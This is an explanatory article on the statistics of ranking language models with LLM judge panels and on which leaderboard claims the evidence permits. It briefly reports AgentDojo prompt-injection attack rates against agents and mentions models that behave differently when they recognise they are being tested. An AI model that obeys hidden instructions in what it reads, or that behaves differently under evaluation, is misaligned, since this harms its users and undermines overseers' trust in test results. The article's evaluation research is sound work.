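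A publisher who wants a ranking to hold after its judges are replaced has to treat those language models as a random sample. Developers keep replacing their models, and Ayyagari's rankings changed even when a newer version of the same judge replaced the old one. The sampling uncertainty is smaller if the ranking only has to hold for the good judges available now, because there are few of them. If only six exist and the panel includes five, very little uncertainty about the sixth remains, and the usual correction for sampling from a small group lowers the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.6.

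A single judge's verdicts can't show how much judges differ, although some statistics calculated from them seem to. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers against checklists and calculated a common reliability coefficient from its verdicts. The coefficient was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for error-free marks on the same answers, even though Haiku was wrong on 4.7% of checklist items. The coefficient therefore mostly reflected the set of answers. Zhu concludes that drawing conclusions about the judge requires either correct labels or a design that varies the judge or its instructions.

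### Five judges, three winners

In the *CyclicJudge* experiments, five models each answered the MT-Bench prompts ten times, and the same five models judged all the answers. The table shows the average scores.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8.02 | 7.91 | 7.96 | 7.87 | 8.02 |
| Llama | 8.98 | 8.81 | 9.06 | 8.71 | 8.39 |
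| GPT | 8.20 | 8.67 | 7.91 | 6.90 | 6.09 |
| Gemini | 9.88 | 9.71 | 9.62 | 8.58 | 7.16 |
| Claude | 8.68 | 8.49 | 8.52 | 7.26 | 5.99 |
| Average | 8.75 | 8.72 | 8.61 | 7.87 | 7.13 |

The top-ranked model depends on the judge. The Llama judge ranks Claude first, the GPT judge ranks GPT first, and the other three rank Gemini first. The Qwen judge ties Gemini with Qwen, which every other judge ranks last.

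A longer test with one judge doesn't help. The researchers repeatedly picked a judge at random, ranked the five models with it, and checked whether the winner matched the whole panel's. The winners differed in 49% to 51% of repetitions at every budget from 5 to 50 judge calls per prompt. Based on the table, this seems to be because two of the five judges always pick a different winner from the panel's and the Qwen judge probably does so about half the time, which gives an expected mismatch rate of 2.5 out of 5, or 50%.

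With five judges, having every judge score every answer would take five times as many calls as using one judge. *CyclicJudge* instead rotates the judges, so that the first call goes to judge 1, the second to judge 2, and so on. The evaluator shuffles the prompts first, because otherwise one judge might get all the mathematics questions. Each judge contributes equally to a candidate's average, and the number of calls is the same as with one judge.

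The next table compares four ways of using the same number of calls. The second column gives the variance not due to the choice of prompts, for *n* prompts, *B* calls per prompt and *K* judges. Here the judge term is the variation between judges in the average score they give one candidate.

| Assignment | Remaining variance | Winner differs from panel's, 5 calls | Winner differs, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
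| One judge throughout | $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{verdict}})/nB$ | 51% | about 50% |
| Random judge for each answer | $(\sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{verdict}})/nB$ | 33% | 6.7% |
| All judges on each answer | $(K\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{verdict}})/nB$ | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | $(\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{verdict}})/nB$ | 20% | 0.2% |

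Rotating the judges works better than using all of them on each answer because each judge call can score a new answer from the candidate. On a second benchmark, MindEval, which simulates mental-health conversations, four of the five judges already agreed on the full order, and all three multi-judge methods identified the panel's winner every time.

These error rates measure disagreement with the panel, not with the truth. Rotation is an efficient way to estimate these five judges' average verdict, but it reproduces any bias they share and doesn't show whether another panel would agree.

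The table of scores allows a rough test of that. Gemini leads GPT by 0.03 points on average, and the standard deviation of this gap across the five judges is 0.28 points. The 95% interval for the average gap among judges in general runs from about −0.32 to 0.39, so first place is unresolved. Llama's 0.74-point lead over Qwen is also unresolved by this test, although it is more than four standard errors if the five judges are treated as fixed rather than as a sample.

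Of the ten pairs, at least seven are resolved for these five judges, but only four for judges in general. Even those four would fail a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons. Five judges are too few to support much of an order, and these five weren't a random sample. All of them were also candidates, and one was a small, weak model.

Differences in harshness cause a separate problem when a publisher scores new candidates with a different judge than it used for earlier ones. *GIM* (2026) found that its judges' leniency differed by up to 1.10 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 75%. It estimates each judge's leniency and subtracts it, which makes its five judges interchangeable. The correction does not cover a sixth judge and may not carry over to another benchmark. In the *CyclicJudge* data, for example, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench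 and one of the harshest on MindEval.

### How many independent judges does a panel contain?

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine judges from seven model families made the same mistakes. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label.

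If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. With φ = 0 this equals *k*, and with φ = 1 it equals 1. On RewardBench, where the judges choose between two answers and one is known to be better, the average correlation was 0.44, so nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 2.0. On the three sentence tasks they counted as 2.2 to 2.5.

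As the number of judges *k* grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches a ceiling of 1/φ, which is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.44. On the main task, the effective number for five judges was already 90% of the number for nine.

Choosing judges from different families reduced the correlation only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 within families to 0.39 between them. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

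The panel was also no better than its best member.

| Task | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing an answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This comparison understates the benefit of a panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without labels. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

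Kohli measured errors on single items, and such errors don't necessarily change a ranking. If all the judges fail on the same hard prompts but treat every candidate alike, the ranking stays the same. The formula matters for rankings when the judges share a bias towards particular candidates.

Suppose that each judge's gap between A and B differs from the gap people would report, with an SD of 3 points, and that these errors have a correlation of 0.44. The average of nine judges then has a standard error of 3 / √2, or 2.1 points, and an MDE of at least 6 points. The judges' scores alone would suggest a standard error of only 0.75, because the shared part of the error moves all nine gaps together and leaves them differing from one another by an SD of just 2.2 points. The smaller figure is right for a claim about judges of this kind in general, since the shared leaning is part of how such judges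 score A and B, but it is almost three times too small for a claim about what people prefer.

### Weighting judges by how well they agree

If some judges are better than others, a panel could give them more weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this without human labels by adding one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that judge *k* prefers candidate *i* to candidate *j* is

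$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

where *s* is a candidate's strength on a log scale and $\gamma_k$ is how sharply the judge distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. For two candidates whose strengths differ by 1, a judge with a γ of 2 picks the stronger one 88% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.05 picks it 51% of the time. The software estimates the strengths and the γ values together, and verdicts from a judge with a γ near zero hardly affect the ranking.

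This weighting works well against judges whose verdicts are mostly noise. In a pool of six weaker judges and two that the researchers had labelled as strong beforehand, the two strong judges received the highest γ values. On data from Chatbot Arena with ten judges, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. Xu, Tan and colleagues point out that the weighted ranking put GPT-4 first, as most people at the time would have, while the unweighted one put it third. But GPT-4's weighted score was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with an interval of about 0.2 either way, so the order of these two models remains unresolved.

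Without labels, the model can estimate a judge's quality only from its agreement with the ranking, which itself depends on the judges' verdicts. The researchers state that γ doesn't measure objective correctness and that their model assumes errors are independent given the strengths and γ values. Kohli's results suggest that this assumption often fails. If three of five judges favor long answers, they will agree with one another, and the model will tend to give them more weight than the other two. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses a similar model for individual verdicts, also describes its estimate as the panel's consensus preference, not as a guide to correctness.

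Kohli tested an older method of this type, Dawid-Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. It was less accurate than a majority vote on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any of the four datasets.

### When scores cannot reveal the order

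Whether a better formula could recover the true order from the judges' scores alone depends on how many levels the scoring scale has, as *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows.

Take a judge that marks each answer as valid or invalid. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that judges of feedback on student programs typically accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% passes a share

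$$0.96\,g + 0.75\,(1 - g) = 0.75 + 0.21\,g$$

of a candidate's answers, where *g* is the share that are truly valid. The scores are badly inflated, and a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.1, which makes it much harder to detect. But the pass rate still rises with *g*, so with enough data the order comes out right, even though nobody knows the judge's error rates.

This guarantee does not hold with three levels. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two candidates on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

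| | Number of 1s | Number of 2s | Number of 3s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as judged | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.00 |
| B, as judged | 20 | 55 | 25 | 2.05 |
| A, if the judge gives half of all poor answers a 2 | 20 | 70 | 10 | 1.90 |
| B, if the judge gives half of all poor answers a 2 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 1.85 |

B is better if the judge is accurate, but A is better if the judge scores half of the poor answers too high. The judge's scores are identical in both cases, so no amount of data from this judge can show which case is true. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges does not remove the problem in general, because each new judge has unknown error rates. They represent candidates as points inside a triangle whose corners are the judge's typical score patterns for truly poor, middling and good answers. Many triangles fit around the same points, and some of them reverse the order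 of the candidates.

The result applies to some candidates, not all. If two candidates' scores are far enough apart, every plausible triangle gives the same order.

The guarantee for two levels also requires the judge to treat every candidate alike. Suppose the judge in the example accepts 85% of the invalid answers from its own family instead of 75%. A candidate from that family with 90% valid answers then passes 94.9% of the time, while a candidate from outside it with 92% valid answers passes 94.3%. A pass-or-fail scale therefore doesn't protect a ranking from family preference. If a judge is inconsistent only about itself, two such judges and at least four candidates are still enough to recover the order, because when one judge's verdicts on itself are excluded, the other judge can compare it with the rest.

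Vossler and colleagues propose a statistical model that treats a judge's error rates as unknown and includes that uncertainty in the rank intervals. They tested it with two small judges and 19 candidates. On GPQA, its 95% intervals contained a candidate's true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for an ordinary bootstrap. On Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems with three score levels, they did so only 56% of the time when the model assumed that judges treat all candidates alike, and about 90% of the time under the loosest version of that assumption. They recommend varying the assumptions and reporting how far the ranking moves.

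### Averages, majorities and unanimity

The rule for combining judges can also change the order. The next table applies three rules to the MT-Bench scores from *CyclicJudge*.

| Pair | Average gap | Judges that put the first model ahead | All agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and GPT | +0.03 | 4 of 5 | No |
| GPT and Claude | +0.10 | 2 of 5 | No |
| GPT and Llama | +0.85 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Llama and Qwen | +0.74 | 4 of 5 | No |

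Averaging the judges' scores puts GPT above Claude, but most of the judges scored Claude higher. The GPT judge scored its own model 0.76 points above Claude, which outweighed the smaller leads that three other judges gave Claude. Without the GPT and Claude judges, which each scored their own model, Claude leads by 0.07 points.

An average gives more influence to judges that use more of the scale. The Claude judge's scores for the five models span 2.69 points and the Qwen judge's span 0.15, so the Claude judge has far more effect on the order. That is probably an advantage here, since the Qwen judge barely distinguishes the models. Rescaling every judge's scores to the same spread would give the Qwen judge's tiny differences as much influence as the Claude judge's large ones.

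A majority vote limits the influence of one extreme judge, but it ignores the size of the gaps between candidates and may not produce an order. If three judges rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Requiring every judge to agree can't produce such a loop, as long as each judge's own ranking has none. It is a stricter test, because the order must hold under each named judge separately. But it leaves many pairs unresolved. If three judges each have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, and their errors are independent, all three detect it only 51% of the time. One poor judge can also block a well-supported result. The Qwen judge alone prevents a unanimous finding that Llama, GPT or Claude is better than Qwen.

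Unanimity doesn't protect against shared errors either, such as the one mistake that Han and Kim's two best low-cost judges had in common.

The best voting rule depends on how the judges err. Jain and colleagues had 14 judges estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with human labels for six models. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 points. A majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, mostly because many verdicts were missing or badly formatted. After the researchers repaired most of those verdicts, its maximum error fell to 4.8 points. Because the judges rarely rejected anything, a rule that marked feedback invalid when at least four judges objected did better, with a maximum error of 2.8 points. That rule would perform badly with judges that reject too much, and the researchers needed human labels to find the threshold of four.

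### What a small set of human labels adds

Human labels can reveal an error that all the judges share, which comparing the judges with each other cannot do. Jain and colleagues used labelled feedback from five models to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid answers, then corrected the judges' estimates for a new model. This lowered the maximum error to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every candidate, so it would miss a judge's preference for one model family. It also isn't precise enough to order close candidates, since four of the six models had true shares of valid answers between 92.8% and 93.5%, a range smaller than the maximum error.

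Human scores also show which judges to trust on a given task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, used them to train a system that predicts which of ten judges will be reliable for each answer. When the task was to check whether answers stuck to their sources, Kendall's tau with the human scores was 0.58 for a plain average of the ten judges, 0.63 for the best single judge, 0.65 for an average with fixed weights learned from the human scores, and 0.68 for the system that chose judges answer by answer. These figures concern scores for individual answers, so they don't show how much a ranking of models would improve.

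The gains did not extend to checking whether answers were complete, where the fixed weights did worse than the plain average on all three datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether summaries stuck to their sources, but one of the worst judges of whether they were complete. What the system learned transferred only partly to new subject areas, so a publisher should collect labels on the task the ranking covers.

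Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of labels required by more than half. This limit matters most for rankings of the strongest models, which have no stronger judge.

A few hundred labels are therefore more useful for identifying a bad judge than for ordering two close candidates. Suppose the difference between a judge's verdict and a person's varies from prompt to prompt with an SD of 48 points. With 200 labelled prompts, the evaluator could reliably detect a bias of 9.5 points in the gap between A and B. Detecting a bias of 3 points would take about 2,000 prompts.

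## Which claims do the results permit?

Suppose three judges compare candidates A and B on 500 business-writing prompts, and A wins more often under all three. The claim closest to what the publisher measured is that these three judges prefer A's documents, and even that needs a significance test. The claims that A writes better business documents, or that A is the better model, go further beyond the measurement.

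A permissioned claim is a statement that a publisher makes only because the results met a condition fixed before anyone saw the data. Its wording covers six things:

- the comparison (A against B, by win rate);
- the kind of prompts (English business-writing requests, of which the 500 are a sample);
- the judges, by name and version;
- the margin, or how far ahead A must be (zero if any lead counts);
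- the error rate;
- the condition (for example, that a paired test resolves the pair under each judge).

A finished claim might read: "On English business-writing requests, judges X, Y and Z each prefer A to B by a margin above zero. We chose a paired test for each judge before seeing any verdicts, and the chance of publishing this claim if it is false is at most 2.5%." If the publisher leaves out the judges' names, most readers will take the sentence as a claim about quality.

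"Permissioned claim" is not an established term, but related work has similar ideas. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, ask which conclusions an evaluation's records support. Singh (2026), in *DreamBench-SWE*, lists "allowed claims" and forbidden ones. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) applies the idea to statistical reports written by a language model. Before the model writes, a program fixes each claim's numbers and how strongly it may be stated, and gives the model a list of forbidden phrases. In one example, only 8 of 10,041 connections remained after adjustment for body mass index, so the model had to word the finding cautiously and could not write "independent obesity effect". A leaderboard could forbid the phrase "best model" in the same way.

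### A ladder of claims

The same verdicts can support one claim about A and B and fall short of another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A scored 62% on these prompts under judge X | The recorded verdicts |
| A is above B on such prompts under judge X | Prompts that represent the wider kind, and a paired difference that passes the declared test |
| A is above B on such prompts under every judge in the panel | A pass on that test under each judge separately |
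| People prefer A to B on such prompts | Votes from the relevant people, or enough labelled prompts to rule out a judge bias as large as A's lead |
| All the candidates stand in this order | A resolved comparison for every pair, with one error rate for the whole list |

A claim that every judge in the panel prefers A needs no correction for the number of judges. If the claim is false, at least one judge does not prefer A. The publisher would then make the false claim only if that judge's own test wrongly favoured A, which happens at most 2.5% of the time with the usual two-sided 5% test. A claim that *at least one* judge prefers A would need the correction, because each extra judge adds another chance of a false result.

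The judges' preferences don't establish what people prefer. People may prefer A even if one judge on the panel doesn't, and they may not prefer A even if the whole panel does. A few hundred human-labelled prompts rarely settle whether people prefer A, because they can't rule out a judge bias of several points, which is as large as many leads.

A full ordering can be about one judge, a panel or people, so a publisher has to state which.

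### Can anyone check an old claim?

Checking whether a published claim was justified requires the records behind it. Qin and Tong looked for those records in Inspect Evals, a large collection of AI evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute created with two partners. They froze one version of the collection, with 124 eligible evaluations, and tried to reconstruct a past claim for each. They succeeded for 14, and the other 110 lacked something essential.

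For 103 of those 110, the researchers list the first thing missing. In 47 cases, they could not match the available files to the version behind the claim. Another 35 had no outputs from several systems on the same tasks, and 9 had no record of the judge's decisions. The remaining 12 had other problems, such as no rule for unfinished runs. In one security test, a Gemini run stopped after 42 of 78 tasks. Counting the other 36 as failures would invent results, and dropping them would compare Gemini with the other systems on different tasks.

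FrontierScience, a set of 160 science questions, uses a language model as judge. Its grading instructions and code are public, but the judge's decisions on individual answers are not. Running the judge again may produce different verdicts, even at temperature zero. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a claim therefore has to keep each verdict, along with the judge's version and instructions.

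The census does not show that 110 claims are false. Qin and Tong searched only public material linked from the collection, and records may exist elsewhere. Inspect Evals is mainly a library of tests to run, so it is not surprising that many entries lack old results. The 11% success rate describes this collection at one moment, not leaderboards in general.

### What holds under every reading

When the records do exist, there may be several reasonable ways to turn them into scores. Qin and Tong's method is to list the readings they accept, recalculate the answer under each, and keep only what never changes. For a question *q*, recorded evidence *D* and a set of accepted readings $\mathcal{F}$, the possible answers are

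$$\mathcal{I}_q(D, \mathcal{F}) = \{\, q(V(f; D)) : f \in \mathcal{F} \,\}$$

where $V(f; D)$ is the set of scores that reading *f* produces. If this set contains exactly one answer, the claim stands.

The main example is AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against three older models, so lower is better. The recorded attacks are the same throughout, and only how they are counted changes.

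| Reading | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All available runs | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average over groups of tasks that all three models ran | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Only runs where the agent also completed the user's task | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Each model's worst group of tasks | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Qin and Tong accept the first two readings for their main analysis. Both readings rank Claude first, Gemini second and GPT-4o mini third, so the main analysis supports the full order. They treat the other three readings as disputed and include them in a wider check. Claude still ranks first under all five readings, but two of the five put GPT-4o mini ahead of Gemini. A cautious publisher could therefore claim that Claude resisted these attacks best, and would leave the other two models unordered.

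Adding another reading of the results can rule out claims but can't support new ones. Broad claims tend to hold under more readings than detailed ones. If every reading gives the same order, they all give the same winner, but they can agree on the winner and still differ on the rest of the order. The method ignores sampling error, so the difference between two systems also has to pass a significance test.

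Some evaluation results don't support an overall ordering. On the 34 tasks of TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, a run of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 36% of the available partial credit and a run of Claude Sonnet 4 earned 22%. But Haiku fully completed four tasks and Sonnet completed five. Neither is ahead on both measures, though a publisher can still report that Haiku earned more partial credit.

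The method extends to judge panels if each judge counts as one reading. In the *CyclicJudge* scores for five models on MT-Bench, only three of the ten pairs have the same order under all five judges, with Gemini, GPT and Claude each scoring above Llama. Without the Qwen judge, seven pairs have the same order under the remaining four. These pairs put Gemini, GPT and Claude above Llama, and Llama above Qwen, but give no order among the top three.

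### Claim rules written in advance

DreamBench-SWE shows how such rules work when the results disappoint. The benchmark tests memory systems, which store information from a coding agent's earlier sessions. Each of its 60 test tasks depends on something the agent learned in one of those sessions. Singh fixed which results would allow which claims on 4 July 2026. He then ran each memory system three times per task, which made 180 runs per system. The table gives five of Singh's rules. The "hybrid" is the elaborate memory system that Singh built, and its main rival simply stores past events word for word.

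| Claim | Condition fixed beforehand | Result | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hybrid beats word-for-word storage | A positive difference with a corrected p-value below 0.05 | 95 successes against 89, corrected p-value 1.0 | No |
| The hybrid retrieves mostly relevant memories | At least 45% of retrieved memories are useful, and at most 15 points fewer than the rival's | 26%, against 56% for the rival | No |
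| The hybrid's success rate is stable between runs | A spread of at most 16 points | 1.7 points | Yes |
| Four tasks test whether agents reject false lessons | An agent without memory usually fails them | It passed all 12 runs | No |
| The findings carry over to another model | A separate test with a second model | Not run | No |

Singh also banned some claims whatever the results, including that a non-significant difference shows equivalence and that the findings apply to production software in general. The hybrid had six more successes. Singh reports only that the study did not establish an advantage, and therefore doesn't call the hybrid better or just as good.

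The results missed one condition by a single session. An agent without memory had to pass at least 288 of the 360 preparatory sessions (80%), so that its later failures would point to missing memory rather than poor coding. It passed 287. Singh kept the threshold and dropped the claim that every later failure was a memory failure.

In a follow-up study, a commercial memory service succeeded in 97 of 180 runs and word-for-word storage in 82 (p = 0.027). Singh did not claim that the service was better. The comparison was not among those registered for a claim, and the p-value rose to 0.22 when Singh reduced the three runs of each task to a majority result. Three of the six registered comparisons with the memory-free agent could not go ahead because the systems involved failed preliminary checks. Singh still corrected for all six, which prevents a researcher from making significance easier to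 reach by dropping tests.

These rules constrained a researcher who had built one of the competing systems, but when they were written, Singh already knew the results of the earlier studies that supplied 30 of the 60 tasks. Singh disclosed this and set quotas for different types of task to limit the influence of that knowledge.

### Claims that do not chain

Readers often want to combine two supported claims into a third. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that this inference can fail even when both claims are sound.

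Sometimes the results and the claim drawn from them concern different things. Suppose a model in one study answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers in another catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measured omissions. If the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the memos will be seriously defective.

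The failure can also occur when the claims fit together perfectly. Suppose 10% of drafts from system A are defective and 20% from system B, and that reviewers catch 90% of all the defects in an equal number of drafts from each. Multiplying these figures leaves defects in 1% of A's final memos and 2% of B's. But the 90% is an average. If A's errors are subtle and B's are obvious, reviewers might catch 70% of A's and all of B's, which gives the same average. Defects then remain in 3% of A's memos and none of B's, so the order reverses. To predict the final quality, an evaluator needs the catch rate for each system separately:

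$$P(\text{final defect} \mid \text{system}) = P(\text{draft defect} \mid \text{system}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{draft defect, system})$$

Inferring practical usefulness from a benchmark can fail in the same way. Suppose two models are level on an index that combines many benchmarks. A consultancy gives them some of its own past assignments, and its staff grade the results by hand. One model averages 80% and the other 60%. It is still reasonable to say that the models are level on the index, but it does not follow that they are equally useful to the consultancy.

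Reynolds calls this kind of direct test a replacement because it answers the practical question without using the benchmark. It doesn't show that the index is wrong, and its result may not apply to other kinds of work. A law firm, for example, can't assume that the 20-point lead on the consultancy's assignments would carry over to contracts. The firm would learn more from a small test on its own documents, with the pass mark set in advance.

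Reynolds describes such a test with invented results. The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos, and it checks 200 memos of each type. It also rules out any memo type in which a citation that leads nowhere remains after review. With one defective memo and no such citation, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, and the claim is supported. With two defective memos, the upper bound is 3.11%, and the claim is unresolved. With 18, the *lower* bound is 5.9%, and the claim is defeated. The "unresolved" outcome keeps the firm from treating a memo type as shown to be safe or unsafe when the results show neither.

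### The argument from joint probability

The main argument for publishing selected claims instead of a full ranking is arithmetic. A strict order of ten candidates is correct only if all nine neighbouring pairs are in the right order (the other 36 pairs then follow). If each of the nine claims is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that the whole order is correct is

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

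For a 95% chance of a correct list, each claim would have to be about 99.4% likely.

Neighbouring claims aren't independent, because each candidate in the middle of the list appears in two of them. Depending on how the errors are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. The probability that a claim is true also depends on how plausible it was before the test, so a claim that passes a test at the 5% level isn't necessarily 95% likely to be true.

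Real lists are usually weaker than this example. With Gemini 2.5 Pro judging Arena-Hard, Ayyagari found that six of the nine neighbouring pairs fell short of 95%. Suppose those six claims are each 75% likely and the other three 99%. If all nine are independent, the full order has a 17% chance of being correct. A publisher who made only the three strong claims would have a 97% chance of being right about all of them.

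### Is a cautious claim worth publishing?

One objection is that cautious claims avoid errors by giving readers little information. For example, a rule that leaves 40 of 45 pairs unordered could be highly accurate on the other five.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a reporting rule, so a publisher should also give the rule's coverage, the share of comparisons on which it allowed a conclusion. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which deals with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, suggests another safeguard. Its reports print the original claim beside the restricted one, with the reason for the change, so readers can see how much of the claim was removed.

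A modest claim can still be useful if the results could have contradicted it. "Claude resisted these attacks best" doesn't rank the other two models, but it is enough for someone choosing one of the three, and any of the five readings could have contradicted it. A condition that almost any result would meet gives readers no reason to trust a claim, but Singh's conditions were strict enough that the results failed several of them.

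Even when an evaluation can't establish which of two systems is better, its scores can still help someone choose between them. A reader who has to pick A or B today, at the same price, should take A if it is 75% likely to be better. The report should therefore include the scores and their uncertainty, but it should not present that best guess as a finding.

### Can a publisher choose the conditions to suit the result?

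A more serious objection is that whoever sets the conditions can control which claims the results permit. In the MT-Bench example, removing one judge raised the number of supported pairs from three to seven. Qin and Tong found the same problem when they compared three versions of a search method. Under five measures of search quality, one version always came first, so two of the three pairs kept their order. When they expanded the check to 25 combinations of measure and cut-off, each version came first at least once, so no pair kept its order.

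Fixing the conditions for a claim before the data arrive prevents the crudest form of fitting them to the results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives a simple test for margins, which is whether the publisher could have written the number down before running the evaluation. A measured difference of 1.4 points is a result, and a publisher who then declares 1.5 points "too small to matter" has not set a margin in this sense.

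Fixing the analysis early is not enough if the publisher already knows roughly how the candidates will do. A company that has seen one judge favour its model can put that judge on the panel months before the official test. Publishing a second, wider analysis helps readers see which claims depend on the narrow choice. Across the three cases that Qin and Tong picked for close study, 13 of the 15 pairs that held in the main analysis also held when they added the disputed readings, and no winner changed. They chose those cases deliberately, so the figures do not show how often this would happen elsewhere.

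If the publisher releases the individual verdicts, outsiders can also repeat the calculation with their own choice of judges. But they can't recover results for a judge or a type of prompt that the publisher never tried. In AgentDojo, only one of the five readings came from the benchmark itself, and Qin and Tong proposed the other four. Their software can confirm that Claude comes first under all five, but people still have to decide whether the selection was fair.

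## When should an ordering be withheld, and what should be published instead?

A publisher who sets a condition for each claim also has to decide what to do with the pairs of models that fail it. If the publisher leaves them out, readers will infer an order from the layout of the table. A safer approach is to label every pair as resolved, unresolved or contested, and use the labels to decide what to publish.

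### A procedure

Before collecting any verdicts, the publisher chooses the prompts, the judges, the paired test and the number of pairs to correct for. The remaining steps need little discretion:

1. Check the scoring. If the software rejects correct answers, or a judge does badly on a small set of prompts with known answers, publish no order until someone has fixed the problem.
2. Run the paired test for each pair of candidates under each judge, with the threshold corrected for the number of pairs.
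3. Label a pair *resolved* if every judge significantly prefers the same candidate, *contested* if two judges significantly prefer opposite candidates, and *unresolved* in all other cases.
4. Publish the result in the form that the labels allow.

| Labels | What to publish |
|---|---|
| All pairs resolved | The full order |
| Some pairs resolved, the rest unresolved | Tie-classes, plus any resolved pairs within a class |
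| At least one pair contested | Separate results for each judge, plus whatever holds under all of them |
| All pairs unresolved | No order, only the scores and their uncertainty |

The publisher may draw a boundary between two tie-classes only if every candidate above it is resolved against every candidate below it. In the earlier example, A beat C but B was tied with both, so no boundary is possible. The publisher would put all three in one class and add that A is above C.

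A pair is contested only if judges rank it in opposite orders and at least one judge on each side passes the paired test across prompts. Gemini and the three Claude judges consistently disagreed about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, for example, but all of Ayyagari's runs used the same prompts, so that consistency can't replace the test.

Unresolved and contested pairs need different follow-up work. More prompts may settle an unresolved pair, but for a contested pair they will only make the judges' disagreement clearer, so the publisher has to find out why the judges differ.

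A looser rule could publish a pair when most of the judges agree, but majorities can form a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) describes a method that orders a pair only if the share of rankers voting for that order exceeds a threshold, and warns that a low threshold can produce such loops. Each judge's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a loop of three candidates, so a threshold of two thirds rules these loops out. With five candidates, the threshold has to be 80%, which a panel of three or four judges can exceed only if all of them agree.

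### Why the number of judges needs no correction

Statisticians call a rule that requires every judge's test to pass an "intersection-union test". A false claim can pass only if the test for a judge that does not prefer A wrongly shows that it does, so the error rate is at most 2.5%. A fourth judge adds another test to pass, so it can't raise that limit.

The US Food and Drug Administration applies the same reasoning to drug trials. Its *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a migraine drug that has to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Each test uses the ordinary threshold because the trial succeeds only if the drug passes both. If success on *either* measure were enough, the chance of wrongly declaring a benefit would rise from 2.5% to about 5%. If success on any one of ten independent measures were enough, it would be about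 22%.

The number of *pairs* still needs a correction, since each pair is a separate claim that could be false.

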